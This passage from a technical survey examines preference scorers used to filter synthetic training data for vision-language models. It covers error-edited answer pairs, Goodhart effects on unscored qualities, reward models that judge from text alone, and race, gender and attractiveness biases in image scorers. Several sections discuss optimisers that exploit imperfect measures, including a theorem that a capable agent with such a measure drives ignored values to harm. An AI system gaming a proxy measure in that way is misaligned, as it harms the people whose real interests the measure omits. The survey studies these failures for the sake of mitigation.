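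*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) also takes both answers from one model, the one it trains. The rejected answer is a response in which a check found hallucinations, and the preferred answer is the model's own corrected and enriched version of it. This avoids differences in style between models, but the enriched answers may well be longer, so the pairs still need a length check.

### Editing errors into good answers

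A developer can also start from a good answer and add an error to it. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 30,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It kept the existing answer as the preferred one and used GPT-4o to create the rejected one by changing only the words that mattered for the question. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes visible in the image."

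The team sorted the questions into ten categories, including colour, size, counting and spatial position, and wrote separate editing instructions for each. General instructions had often led to irrelevant or wordy changes. To keep the errors varied, they banned the replacements that GPT-4o had recently used most, such as particular colours. They also balanced the number of questions answered "yes" and "no", because the original data contained far more "yes" answers.

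GPT-4o made the edits using only the text, so it could accidentally produce another true answer. Three annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 500 pairs and found that 97% of the rejected answers were wrong in the intended way.

Wadhawan and colleagues compared their pairs with four other datasets for vision-language models. The second column below gives the average number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer in a pair into the other.

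| Dataset | Word edits between the answers | Average length gap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 |

VaPR's pairs differ less partly because many of its answers are short. Among answers of more than 100 tokens, its pairs still differ by only 19 edits and 8 tokens, compared with 53 to 97 edits and 18 to 27 tokens for the others.

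The team trained six models with DPO on these pairs. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on the VaPR data without the contrast between answers. The table shows results for two of the models on six of the ten benchmarks.

| Model | LLaVA-Bench | CV-Bench | MMStar | MMMU | POPE | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.8 | 62.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 85.9 | 12.7 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 64.0 | 59.5 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 83.1 | 12.2 |
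| with DPO | 76.2 | 62.9 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 85.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101.4 | 80.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 | 86.3 | 32.0 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 80.2 | 69.4 | 56.1 | 48.1 | 82.8 | 23.8 |
| with DPO | 101.5 | 81.1 | 62.5 | 50.6 | 86.9 | 32.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models worse on every benchmark, while DPO improved most scores, so the gains come from the contrast between the answers. This is clearest for Qwen2.5-VL, whose own answers were probably better than the dataset's. Training it to copy the dataset's answers lowered its LLaVA-Bench score by 21 points, but it could still learn from the difference between a correct answer and an incorrect one.

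The average gains over the ten benchmarks were 6.5% for the LLaVA models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. These are relative gains, so a small rise from a low score appears as a large gain. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, about two thirds of the average gain comes from the three benchmarks that GPT-4 grades. The improvements on tests with fixed answers are smaller but fairly consistent, especially on NaturalBench, which pairs similar images that require different answers to the same question.

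In a separate comparison with equal training time, Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 VaPR pairs, 17,000 POVID pairs, and 10,000 SIMA pairs. GPT-4V writes the rejected answers in POVID, while in SIMA the model being trained writes both answers and picks the better one. The model trained on VaPR scored 74.4 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 67.2 for POVID and 68.5 for SIMA.

The model's accuracy on the training pairs suggests why. With POVID, the model soon ranked every pair correctly, which the team takes as a sign that it had found a shortcut in length or style. With SIMA, it never ranked more than 50% of the pairs correctly. In about 20% of SIMA's pairs, the two answers were identical, so the model could learn nothing from them because the two ratios in the DPO loss always stay equal. In many of the rest, the answers were nearly identical. The answers in a useful pair need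 to differ clearly in content but little in other ways, such as length or style.

VaPR also made the models say "yes" less often on NaturalBench, and some ended up saying "no" more often than "yes". Wadhawan and colleagues present this as correcting the usual bias towards "yes", but too many "no" answers are also a bias, since NaturalBench pairs its images so that the answers differ. As with SynthAlign, precision and recall are worth checking separately.

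The method also works with an open model as the editor. When Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o, the trained models reached 99% of the original performance. Qwen3 sometimes changed one detail without changing others that depended on it, whereas GPT-4o also turned the bathroom into a kitchen when it replaced a bathtub with an oven. Because Qwen3's edits could be inconsistent, the team left out captions and abstract reasoning questions.

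VaPR uses no preference scorer and requires answers that are already known to be good. A developer who has only synthetic answers could use a scorer to choose the best of several candidates, then have a language model edit an error into it, as VaPR does. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest something similar for answers that a model has rated itself. The scorer would then only have to find a good answer, and the pair would no longer need the weakest candidate, which may differ from the best mainly in style. However, if the chosen answer already contained a hallucination outside the edited words, both answers in the pair would repeat it, and DPO would have no contrast from which to correct it.

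## What happens to qualities the scorer does not measure

A filter that selects for one quality can also change qualities it doesn't score. If a scored and an unscored quality tend to rise together, the filter improves both. For example, rambling answers may be false more often than short ones, so a scorer that only penalises rambling would also remove some false answers. If the two qualities are unrelated, the average of the unscored one stays the same, however strict the filter is. If they trade off, the filter makes the unscored one worse. The scorer in *Filter & Align* favoured long, detailed captions, and the model trained on its selection was worse at recognising objects than one trained on CLIP's selection.

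### A calculation with two aspects

Let *F* be an answer's style and *G* its grounding, each measured in standard deviations from the average of the pool. Suppose that people value an answer at 3*G* + *F*, so grounding matters three times as much as style, and that the scorer sees only *F*. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is ρ, raising the average of *F* by one unit changes the average of *G* by ρ units. Keeping the top 10% by style raises *F* by 1.76, so average value changes by

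$$1.76\,(1 + 3\rho).$$

| Correlation of *F* and *G* | Change in grounding | Change in value | Pairs on which scorer and people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.53 | +3.33 | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | +1.76 | 60% |
| −0.2 | −0.35 | +0.70 | 54% |
| −1/3 | −0.59 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.4 | −0.70 | −0.35 | 48% |

At a correlation of −0.2, people prefer the kept answers overall, although those answers match the images less well. A developer who asks people only which set they prefer would miss this loss. At a correlation of −1/3, filtering makes the answers neither better nor worse overall, and the scorer agrees with people's overall judgement on exactly half of random pairs. In this model, agreement below half means that the filter does harm overall, but grounding can still get worse when agreement is above half.

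The change in value depends heavily on which aspect the scorer measures. A scorer that measured only grounding would change value by 1.76(3 + ρ), which is positive at every possible correlation ρ. At ρ = −0.4 the gain is 4.56, close to the 4.84 from a perfect scorer that measures both aspects and weights them correctly.

The correlation between style and grounding depends on the pool, so an earlier filter can change it. Suppose the two start out unrelated, and a first filter keeps the 30% of answers with the highest *F* + *G*. Among these answers the correlation is about −0.58, because an answer with poor grounding could pass only if its style was excellent. The first filter raises average value by 3.3. If a second filter then keeps only the 10% of these answers with the best style, the total gain falls to 2.7.

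### What the linear, normal model leaves out

Under the formula 3*G* + *F*, enough style can make up for any falsehood, but a well-written wrong answer doesn't help a blind user who asks which bus is coming. The correlation may also vary along the scale. For example, captions could become more accurate as they grow from three words to thirty, then less accurate once the model has described everything it can detect in the image.

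In the linear model, tightening the filter enlarges its effect but never turns a gain into a loss. Keeping the top 1%, for example, changes value by 2.67(1 + 3ρ). This pattern need not hold when the scorer sometimes makes very large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a score as the true goal plus an error, and examines how the goal changes among items above a threshold as the threshold rises. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising, even though score and goal become less correlated among the items that remain.

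In their other example, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, so the highest scores come mostly from errors. The errors also tend to be larger when the goal is low, so the average goal falls towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a general pattern in which selection becomes useless, and then harmful, as extreme errors grow more common relative to the goal. The example from Majka and El-Mhamdi does not fully fit this pattern, because its goal falls faster when extreme errors are somewhat rarer, which shows that the effect of selection depends on how the errors vary with the goal as well as on how large they get.

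These results describe a threshold that rises without limit, and a filter's threshold stops well before that. The problem can still appear at ordinary keep rates. Suppose 1% of the answers in a pool share a formatting quirk that the scorer always ranks at the top, and all of them are false. These answers make up 10% of the training set at a keep rate of 10%, and all of it at a keep rate of 1%.

### When an incomplete measure must do harm

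Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a much stronger result about measures that leave something out. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources keep them from all growing at once. An AI agent receives a fixed measure that covers only some of these attributes. It changes the world step by step to raise its score on that measure, without stopping short of the highest score it can reach.

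If this process settles, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as any of them is above its minimum, the agent can give up a little of it to gain more of a measured one.

That alone need not make the person worse off. Under the paper's main theorem, the condition for harm is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The agent then eventually pushes value below any given level, provided that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. It is met if each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, the resources needed for each further unit never shrink towards zero, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero.

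The paper illustrates the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system optimises only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. Shifting resources towards the measured pair first raises value to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with 7.07 for each measured attribute and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. The measured score rises throughout, from 6 to 10 to 14.1.

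A single filtering pass doesn't meet these assumptions. An answer can be both accurate and well written, so the two qualities need not compete for a fixed resource, although they may when answers have a strict length limit. A filter also stops once it has kept its set share of answers, and it can't choose anything worse than the worst answer in the pool. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that one pass will do harm, and the two-aspect calculation is a better guide. Many rounds of filtering and retraining come closer to what the theorem describes.

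Another theorem in the same paper, closer to ordinary filtering, guarantees that small steps help if the measure covers the attributes that matter most at the starting point and the agent gives nothing up needlessly. The calculation shows the same pattern, since selecting for grounding alone always helped and selecting for style alone sometimes didn't. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves by a different argument that an imperfect measure can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, although a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with the same kind of measure.

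Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the ignored attributes constant or regularly updating the measure as people see the results. A developer can approximate the first remedy by choosing high-scoring answers so that the kept set matches the pool on other aspects, such as length or subject, but this only works for aspects that someone has thought to measure. The second means having people inspect each filtered set and retraining the scorer before filtering the next one.

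### Scorers that receive the image but hardly use it

A scorer can also fail to measure a quality its developer believes it measures. SynthAlign's answer scorer could not check grounding because it never received the image. A multimodal reward model receives the image but may learn to judge from the text alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Devil Is in the Details* using VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, three datasets of comparisons between answers about images. They trained a scorer on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model InternVL2, and tested every scorer on all three.

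On average, a scorer picked the preferred answer in 91.4% of held-out comparisons from its training dataset, but in 68.1% of comparisons from the two datasets it had not seen. One scorer trained on POVID was right only 47.8% of the time on a new dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

The team then removed the images, during training, during testing or both.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
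|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images lowered these accuracies on familiar data by only 1.2 to 2.8 points on average, so a scorer can do almost as well on a dataset's own test without the images. High accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source is therefore no evidence that a scorer checks whether text is grounded in the image.

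To see how much the scorers relied on such shortcuts, Li and colleagues trained a text-only version of each one and split the new test data by whether that version chose correctly. The scorers with images usually chose correctly on the examples the text-only versions got right. Their accuracy was lower on the rest, by 39.5 points on average and by 14.2 to 57.5 points in individual tests. Part of that gap would exist without any shortcut, since two models with the same starting point and training data tend to fail on the same difficult examples.

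Length explains little of this, since the text-only scorers lost only a little accuracy when the team balanced the test sets by length. The preferred answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID's comparisons, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a rule about length learned from one dataset can easily fail on another. In POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations added, and the additions often describe things the question didn't ask about. A scorer can learn to mark down irrelevant description without learning to check whether it is true. This supports the VaPR developers' suspicion that models trained on POVID had learned a shortcut.

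*MJ1* (2026) calls the problem "visual grounding failure" and defines it as when a judge does better than chance but its scores hardly depend on the image. A quick way to check for this is to score a few hundred answers with the right photographs, then again with photographs from other questions. If the ranking of the answers to each question barely changes, the filter is selecting on text.

### Training against the shortcut

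For their remedy, Li and colleagues train the scorer and its text-only twin side by side. Each comparison counts in the scorer's training with the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}},$$

where the two losses are the Bradley-Terry losses of the twin and the scorer on that comparison. Suppose the text-only twin gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and the scorer gives it 0.90. The losses are 0.05 and 0.11, and the weight is 0.33. If the twin gives 0.30 and the scorer 0.70, the weight is 0.77. Comparisons that can't be settled without the picture therefore count for more. The developer discards the twin after training, so scoring the data takes no longer than before.

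With this method, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on new data but fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have rejected the better scorer. Scorers built on smaller models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on new data.

The team also used InternVL2 to generate 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, then used the scorers to select the best. GPT-4o graded the selected answers. MMHal-V measures faithfulness to the image. Higher scores are better in every column.

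| Chosen by | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| Standard scorer, VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| Reweighted scorer, VLFeedback | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| Standard scorer, POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| Reweighted scorer, POVID | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| Standard scorer, RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| Reweighted scorer, RLHF-V | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

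Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons, though several of the differences are small. Selection with the standard RLHF-V scorer made answers more faithful but lowered MM-Vet, a test of combined skills, by 3.5 points compared with no selection. The standard POVID scorer also improved faithfulness but lowered LLaVA-Bench by 3.7 points, a difference that could be chance because the benchmark has 60 questions.

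The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as reweighting. On MM-Vet, the standard scorer trained on VLFeedback beat both reweighted scorers trained on the other two datasets.

### Helpfulness and safety over thirty rounds

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what happens to a quality that selection ignores. The experiment, in the appendix, used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small text model. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 continuations of prompts, a scorer selected among them with odds that rose with the score, and the model trained on the selected texts. ArmoRM scored helpfulness. Llama Guard, which detects unsafe text, scored safety as one minus the probability that a text is unsafe.

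Selecting for helpfulness alone raised helpfulness and reduced safety. Selecting for safety alone did the opposite. Choosing between the two scorers at random each time, with equal odds, kept both qualities at competitive levels. The model's texts also stayed more varied, with about 60% of their two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47–49% under either scorer alone.

It is less clear why the ignored aspect fell. Helpfulness and safety may trade off, since a model that refuses more requests is safer and less helpful. But a model that trains on its own output for 30 rounds also tends to degrade, and selection does nothing to prevent this in an aspect it ignores. The paper does not report a run with randomly selected texts, which would have separated the two explanations. It also appears to measure its results with the same two scorers, so the experiment shows changes in their scores rather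 than in people's judgements.

An experiment by Falahati and colleagues shows that a quality the scorer ignores can lose variety too. They retrained an image generator for 25 rounds on its own pictures, selected by PickScore, ImageReward, a predictor of aesthetic ratings, or mixtures of these. When only PickScore and ImageReward were mixed, the pictures' aesthetic scores varied about as little as under a single scorer. They stayed much more varied when the mixture included the aesthetic predictor.

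### Ways to combine several aspects

A developer who scores each aspect separately needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision about whether to keep an example. The table applies several rules to the example in which style and grounding have a correlation of −0.4. Each rule keeps 10% of the pool, and the results assume that each scorer measures its aspect perfectly.

| Rule | Change in grounding | Change in style | Change in value |
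|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | −0.70 | +1.76 | −0.35 |
| Alternate between style and grounding | +0.53 | +0.53 | +2.11 |
| Drop the worse half on grounding, then rank by style | +0.61 | +1.00 | +2.82 |
| Equal weights | +0.96 | +0.96 | +3.84 |
| Grounding only | +1.76 | −0.70 | +4.56 |
| Correct weights | +1.65 | −0.13 | +4.84 |

Every rule that includes grounding does far better than selecting for style alone. The ranking of the other rules depends on the assumption that value is a linear sum, which favours weighted sums over thresholds.

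A developer who uses one scorer per aspect assumes that they can list the aspects in advance and that each scorer measures little besides its own aspect. The second assumption is often wrong. For example, separate scores can all reward wordiness, as ArmoRM's uncorrected ratings do. Separate scores let the developer see trade-offs that a single score would hide, but they can't protect an aspect that nobody listed.

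A minimum threshold for an aspect makes sense if no other strength can make up for a score below it, which is a reasonable assumption for unsafe answers and invented objects. Scores must also be comparable across images and questions. Thresholds remove more data when aspects trade off. Two thresholds that each pass half the pool together keep 25% of it if the aspects are unrelated, but only 18% if their correlation is −0.4.

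A developer who uses a weighted sum assumes that they know how much of one aspect people would give up for another, and that this rate is the same for good and bad answers. In the table, giving grounding and style equal weight instead of three to one loses about a fifth of the possible gain, a small loss compared with leaving grounding out. Under stronger optimisation, wrong weights can do much more harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by the philosopher Sven Neth that the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers only measures that omit an attribute entirely. The paper therefore studies measures that reward every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

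The paper considers the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. It proves that there is always a measure that rewards every attribute but still leads a powerful optimiser to the state people like least. In its example, an agent that runs a restaurant is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely. The theorem does not show that such measures are likely. The paper also recommends limiting optimisation, for instance by choosing from a top share of the options instead of always taking the best, which is how a filter with a moderate keep rate works.

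A score's effective weight may also differ from the weight the developer assigned. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes a reward for models that process images and sound, in which a judge's visual and audio scores had equal weight. The judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the audio score, so the reward favoured visual descriptions. The same can happen in a filter when one score varies more than another. If the style scores in the example spread three times as widely as the grounding scores, adding them with equal weights raises value by 1.27 instead of 3.84. Dividing each score by its standard deviation in the pool before adding them avoids this.

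Alternating between scorers doesn't require weights or a common scale, but the developer must decide how often to use each scorer. It assumes that an answer chosen for one aspect is acceptable even if it is poor on the other. Alternating keeps different kinds of good answers in the data, but it raises the average less than a weighted sum does. The proofs that support it assume that the answers each scorer rates highest form a separate group and that selection favours nothing in between, whereas for style and grounding, a developer most wants the answers in between.

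If safety is one of the aspects, alternating between them in a single pass is risky because half the training set has not been checked by a safety scorer. It makes more sense to set minimum thresholds for safety and grounding first, then rank the remaining answers by a weighted sum that still includes grounding.

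## Beauty, race and gender in image preference scorers

A scorer can also reward qualities its developers did not intend it to measure, including the beauty, race and gender of people in images. This matters for vision-language models because developers use image scorers to choose some of the models' synthetic training images. SynthAlign, for example, used ImageReward to keep one of every four generated images. If a filter keeps mostly young women for the prompt "a nurse at work", the training data will contain few older or male nurses, and a model trained on it may later mislabel a male nurse in a photograph as a doctor. The studies below examine scorers and image or video generators, so this harm to vision-language models is plausible but unmeasured.

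### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people confuse beauty with image quality. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were real photographs, but the participants believed that a model had generated all four. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

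The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set, since generation faults can't explain a preference between them. Participants tended to rank a face higher if they found it more attractive, both when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetics. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just ranked it highly.

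Beauty could also outweigh realism. The team simulated a leaderboard from the rankings, matching less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones. The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 Elo points, but the attractiveness gap in that match was much smaller, at 10 points instead of 34.

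Mannering and colleagues then tested whether scorers had learned the same bias. They took 100 portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 labelled attributes, such as "attractive", "young" or "pale skin". They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face".

| Scorer | Correlation of score with the attractiveness edit | Rank among the 40 attributes |
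|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for CLIP, from which several of these scorers are derived. That suggests the bias came from training on human preferences. ImageReward's annotators had to judge agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, while PickScore's chose the image they personally preferred. The difference between the two scorers fits the result of the user study, but ImageReward also builds on BLIP instead of CLIP, so the annotators' instructions may not fully explain it.

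Captions written for each image mostly weakened the correlations without removing them, though ImageReward's disappeared. This version of the test is closer to a real filter, which scores each image against its own prompt.

An edit meant to change attractiveness may also change other things, including image quality. The team therefore checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections and found a correlation of 0.35 in both. HPSv3 suited this check because its training data included real images, but the other scorers were not tested in the same way.

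In 50,000 ordinary outputs from five image generators, the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across four scorers. If the relationship is linear and scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the top 10% would raise average predicted attractiveness by 0.12 to 0.61 standard deviations. The remaining faces would be noticeably more attractive on average, but some would still be plain.

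### Scores by race and gender

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores differ by race and gender. The team used three collections of synthetic images in which the person's apparent race or gender changes while the rest of the picture stays roughly the same. Five scorers rated the images against prompts about occupations and personal traits, and the team estimated how much of each score depended on race, gender and their combination.

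HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. The order stayed the same for negative prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so it doesn't simply reflect a link between White people and good qualities. VQAScore measures how likely a vision-language model is to answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the text describes. It ranked images of White people higher for positive prompts and lower for negative ones, which is consistent with such a link.

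The effect of gender depended mostly on the occupation in the prompt. Images of men tended to score higher in jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and images of women in jobs that mostly women do. In a substantial number of mostly female occupations, however, the man's image still scored higher, while the reverse did not happen in mostly male ones. A filter that uses these scores can therefore strengthen an existing stereotype. For example, if a generator already draws most nurses as women and images of female nurses score higher, the filter removes more of the men.

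The gender gaps were smaller in a collection whose images showed uniforms and workplaces. Synthetic training images often contain such context, so the gaps measured on portraits without it probably overstate the effect of a typical filter. The paired images also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, and a generator may draw some groups better than others.

For an earlier benchmark, *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) edited images of people in the same occupation or field of study to vary characteristics such as age, race and gender. The two versions in a pair received nearly equal scores 31.0% of the time from PickScore, 40.9% from ImageReward and 55.0% from HPSv2.1. These figures don't show which groups receive higher scores. The ranking of the scorers is also uncertain, because what counts as "nearly equal" depends on the range of scores each one uses.

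### Optimising images for a higher score

Abdel Magid and colleagues also studied what happens when images are optimized for a higher score. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the image generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the random noise it starts from, moving the image towards what the scorer rewards.

One test used everyday prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". After optimisation with PickScore, the share of images that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

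In another test, the prompt named an occupation but no race or gender. The team first searched for noise that produced, say, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", then optimised the image. After optimisation with HPS, 89.2% of the images that had shown non-White people were classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. For images that had shown Black people, the figure was above 80% with both HPS and ImageReward.

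The classifier compared each image with the average CLIP representation of real people who had reported their own race, so it could misclassify a change in lighting or style as a change in race. When the team lowered the score instead of raising it, non-White people mostly remained non-White, so the shift is not just a side effect of altering the noise.

Mannering and colleagues found that optimisation could even override the prompt. They prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 as the scorer. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose too, although the scorer is supposed to reward agreement with the prompt and the new images contradicted it.

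The direction of the gender shift varied between scorers. In a further test of 300 faces with HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. With ImageReward, Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite shift, with more than 39% of the images of women reclassified as men.

Like reinforcement learning, ReNO shifts images toward higher scores much more strongly than a filter, which can only choose among images the generator has already produced. The optimisation results show which way a scorer shifts images, but score differences are a better guide to what a filter will keep.

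### Skin lightness on real and synthetic faces

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested the effect of skin tone by lightening or darkening the skin in photographs of 210 real faces in small steps, leaving the rest of each picture almost unchanged. Xu did the same with 54 faces from the image generator SDXL to compare real and synthetic images.

LAION-Aesthetics, a predictor of aesthetic ratings, and PickScore both gave photographs of real faces lower scores after edits that lightened or darkened the skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores by about as much. The simplest explanation is that these two scorers penalise departures from the original photograph, whatever the skin tone. HPSv2's scores hardly changed after the edits, and any change in ImageReward's scores was too small to establish.

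Even the two clearer cases have exceptions. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, so it doesn't reward fidelity in general, which is itself a fault in a scorer used to select training images.

Xu also simulated best-of-4 selection and measured how far it shifted the average skin tone compared with a random choice. The table gives the shift in degrees on a standard skin-lightness scale, where 26 degrees is about one step of the six-step Fitzpatrick scale used in dermatology.

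| Scorer | Synthetic faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 26.1 darker | 0.2 lighter (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | 14.3 darker | 4.3 lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2 darker | 3.2 darker |
| ImageReward | 0.2 darker (not significant) | 1.3 darker (not significant) |

LAION-Aesthetics scores leaned strongly towards darker skin on synthetic faces but slightly towards lighter skin on real ones. PickScore's small shift towards darker skin appeared on both. Xu attributes the large effects on synthetic faces to the way SDXL draws different skin tones.

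That is a good reason not to treat the synthetic results as evidence about photographs of real people. But a filter for synthetic training data scores synthetic faces, so a quirk of the generator can still determine which faces stay in the training set. A developer should therefore measure the effect on images from the generator that will supply the data.

### What the disagreement leaves standing

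Xu acknowledges that this result doesn't overturn the findings about race. The test subtracts the original photograph's score from the score of each edited version. If a scorer gave every photograph of a Black person a lower score than every photograph of a White person, the subtraction would remove that difference. Changing skin lightness also leaves hair and face shape unchanged.

The images that Abdel Magid and colleagues used capture differences between people, but they mix race with styling, background and generation quality. Xu's comparison of real and synthetic faces shows how misleading such differences can be. Together, the studies support the claim that several scorers score synthetic images of different groups differently. They don't establish that skin lightness is the cause, or that the gaps are equally large in real photographs. Real portraits of different people with the same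 pose and lighting would be a better test.

The evidence on attractiveness is firmer because it includes real photographs and people's rankings. Some correlations on edited faces may still be too high. When Xu stretched or narrowed bodies, scores fell with the amount of distortion (a correlation of −0.40) and were unrelated to body width. Face edits could affect scores in a similar way, and for HPSv3 the correlation was lower on real photographs than on edited ones.

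Xu recounts that Taylor and colleagues used LAION-Aesthetics, a widely used filter, to score about 1.2 billion images. A common cut-off kept a disproportionate number of images whose captions mention women and removed more of those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The audit compared existing images, so differences in subject or photographic style may explain part of the result.

### From preference data to video generators

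In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined human choices, the scorers trained on them, and video generators trained with those scorers for gender and ethnic bias. They began with pairs of images in which one showed a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2.0, annotators preferred men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, they preferred women for 11 of 18. If each activity were equally likely to lean either way, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic, so the evidence of bias is weak in the first dataset and almost absent in the second.

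The team then used the image generator FLUX to generate images of men and women of seven ethnic groups in 42 activities, with 100 images per prompt. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations above women on average, while HPSv2.1, another version of the same scorer, scored women about 0.1 higher, as did PickScore. Neither HPSv2.1's average nor PickScore's differed significantly from that of CLIP, the model they were built from.

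A gap of 0.60 is large enough to matter in an ordinary filter. If half the pool shows women and both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, women would make up 38% of the kept images at a keep rate of 50%, 24% at 10%, and 15% at 1%. With HPSv2.1, women would make up about 54% of the kept images at a keep rate of 10%.

Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored White people slightly below the other groups, not above them as Abdel Magid and colleagues found. One study used everyday scenes, while the other relied partly on portraits. The studies also used different prompts and may have used different versions of HPS. A racial ranking measured on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to how the same scorer will rank groups on another.

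Finally, the team trained a video generator with each scorer and had three vision-language models identify the gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos. The prompts used to measure gender named an ethnic group but no gender, and those used to measure ethnicity named neither.

| Scorer used in training | Men (%) | White people (%) | Ethnic groups that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 4 of 7 |
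| HPSv2.0 | 96 | 87 | 2 of 7 |
| HPSv2.1 | 61 | 93 | 2 of 7 |
| PickScore | 69 | 88 | 5 of 7 |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's bias scores. Each ethnicity score is a group's share minus an "equal share", but the paper's numbers add up only if the equal share is divided among the groups that appeared, so the baseline changes from model to model. The paper says HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White people, but their share appears to have risen from 89% to 93%.

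Most of the racial imbalance existed before scoring. Filtering can't restore groups that the generator rarely depicts, so the developer has to ask for them in the prompts.

The scorers had a much clearer effect on gender. HPSv2.1 reduced the share of men from 90% to 61%, although it scored women only slightly higher on average. Beauty may partly explain this. HPSv2.1 had the strongest correlation with attractiveness in the tests by Mannering and colleagues, and optimising faces for its score made them more feminine.

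### Mitigations and their costs

The simplest change is to ask annotators about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference. In the user study by Mannering and colleagues, this reduced the attractiveness bias but did not remove it. The change requires new annotations, and a scorer trained on them will be less useful to a developer who also wants attractive composition or lighting.

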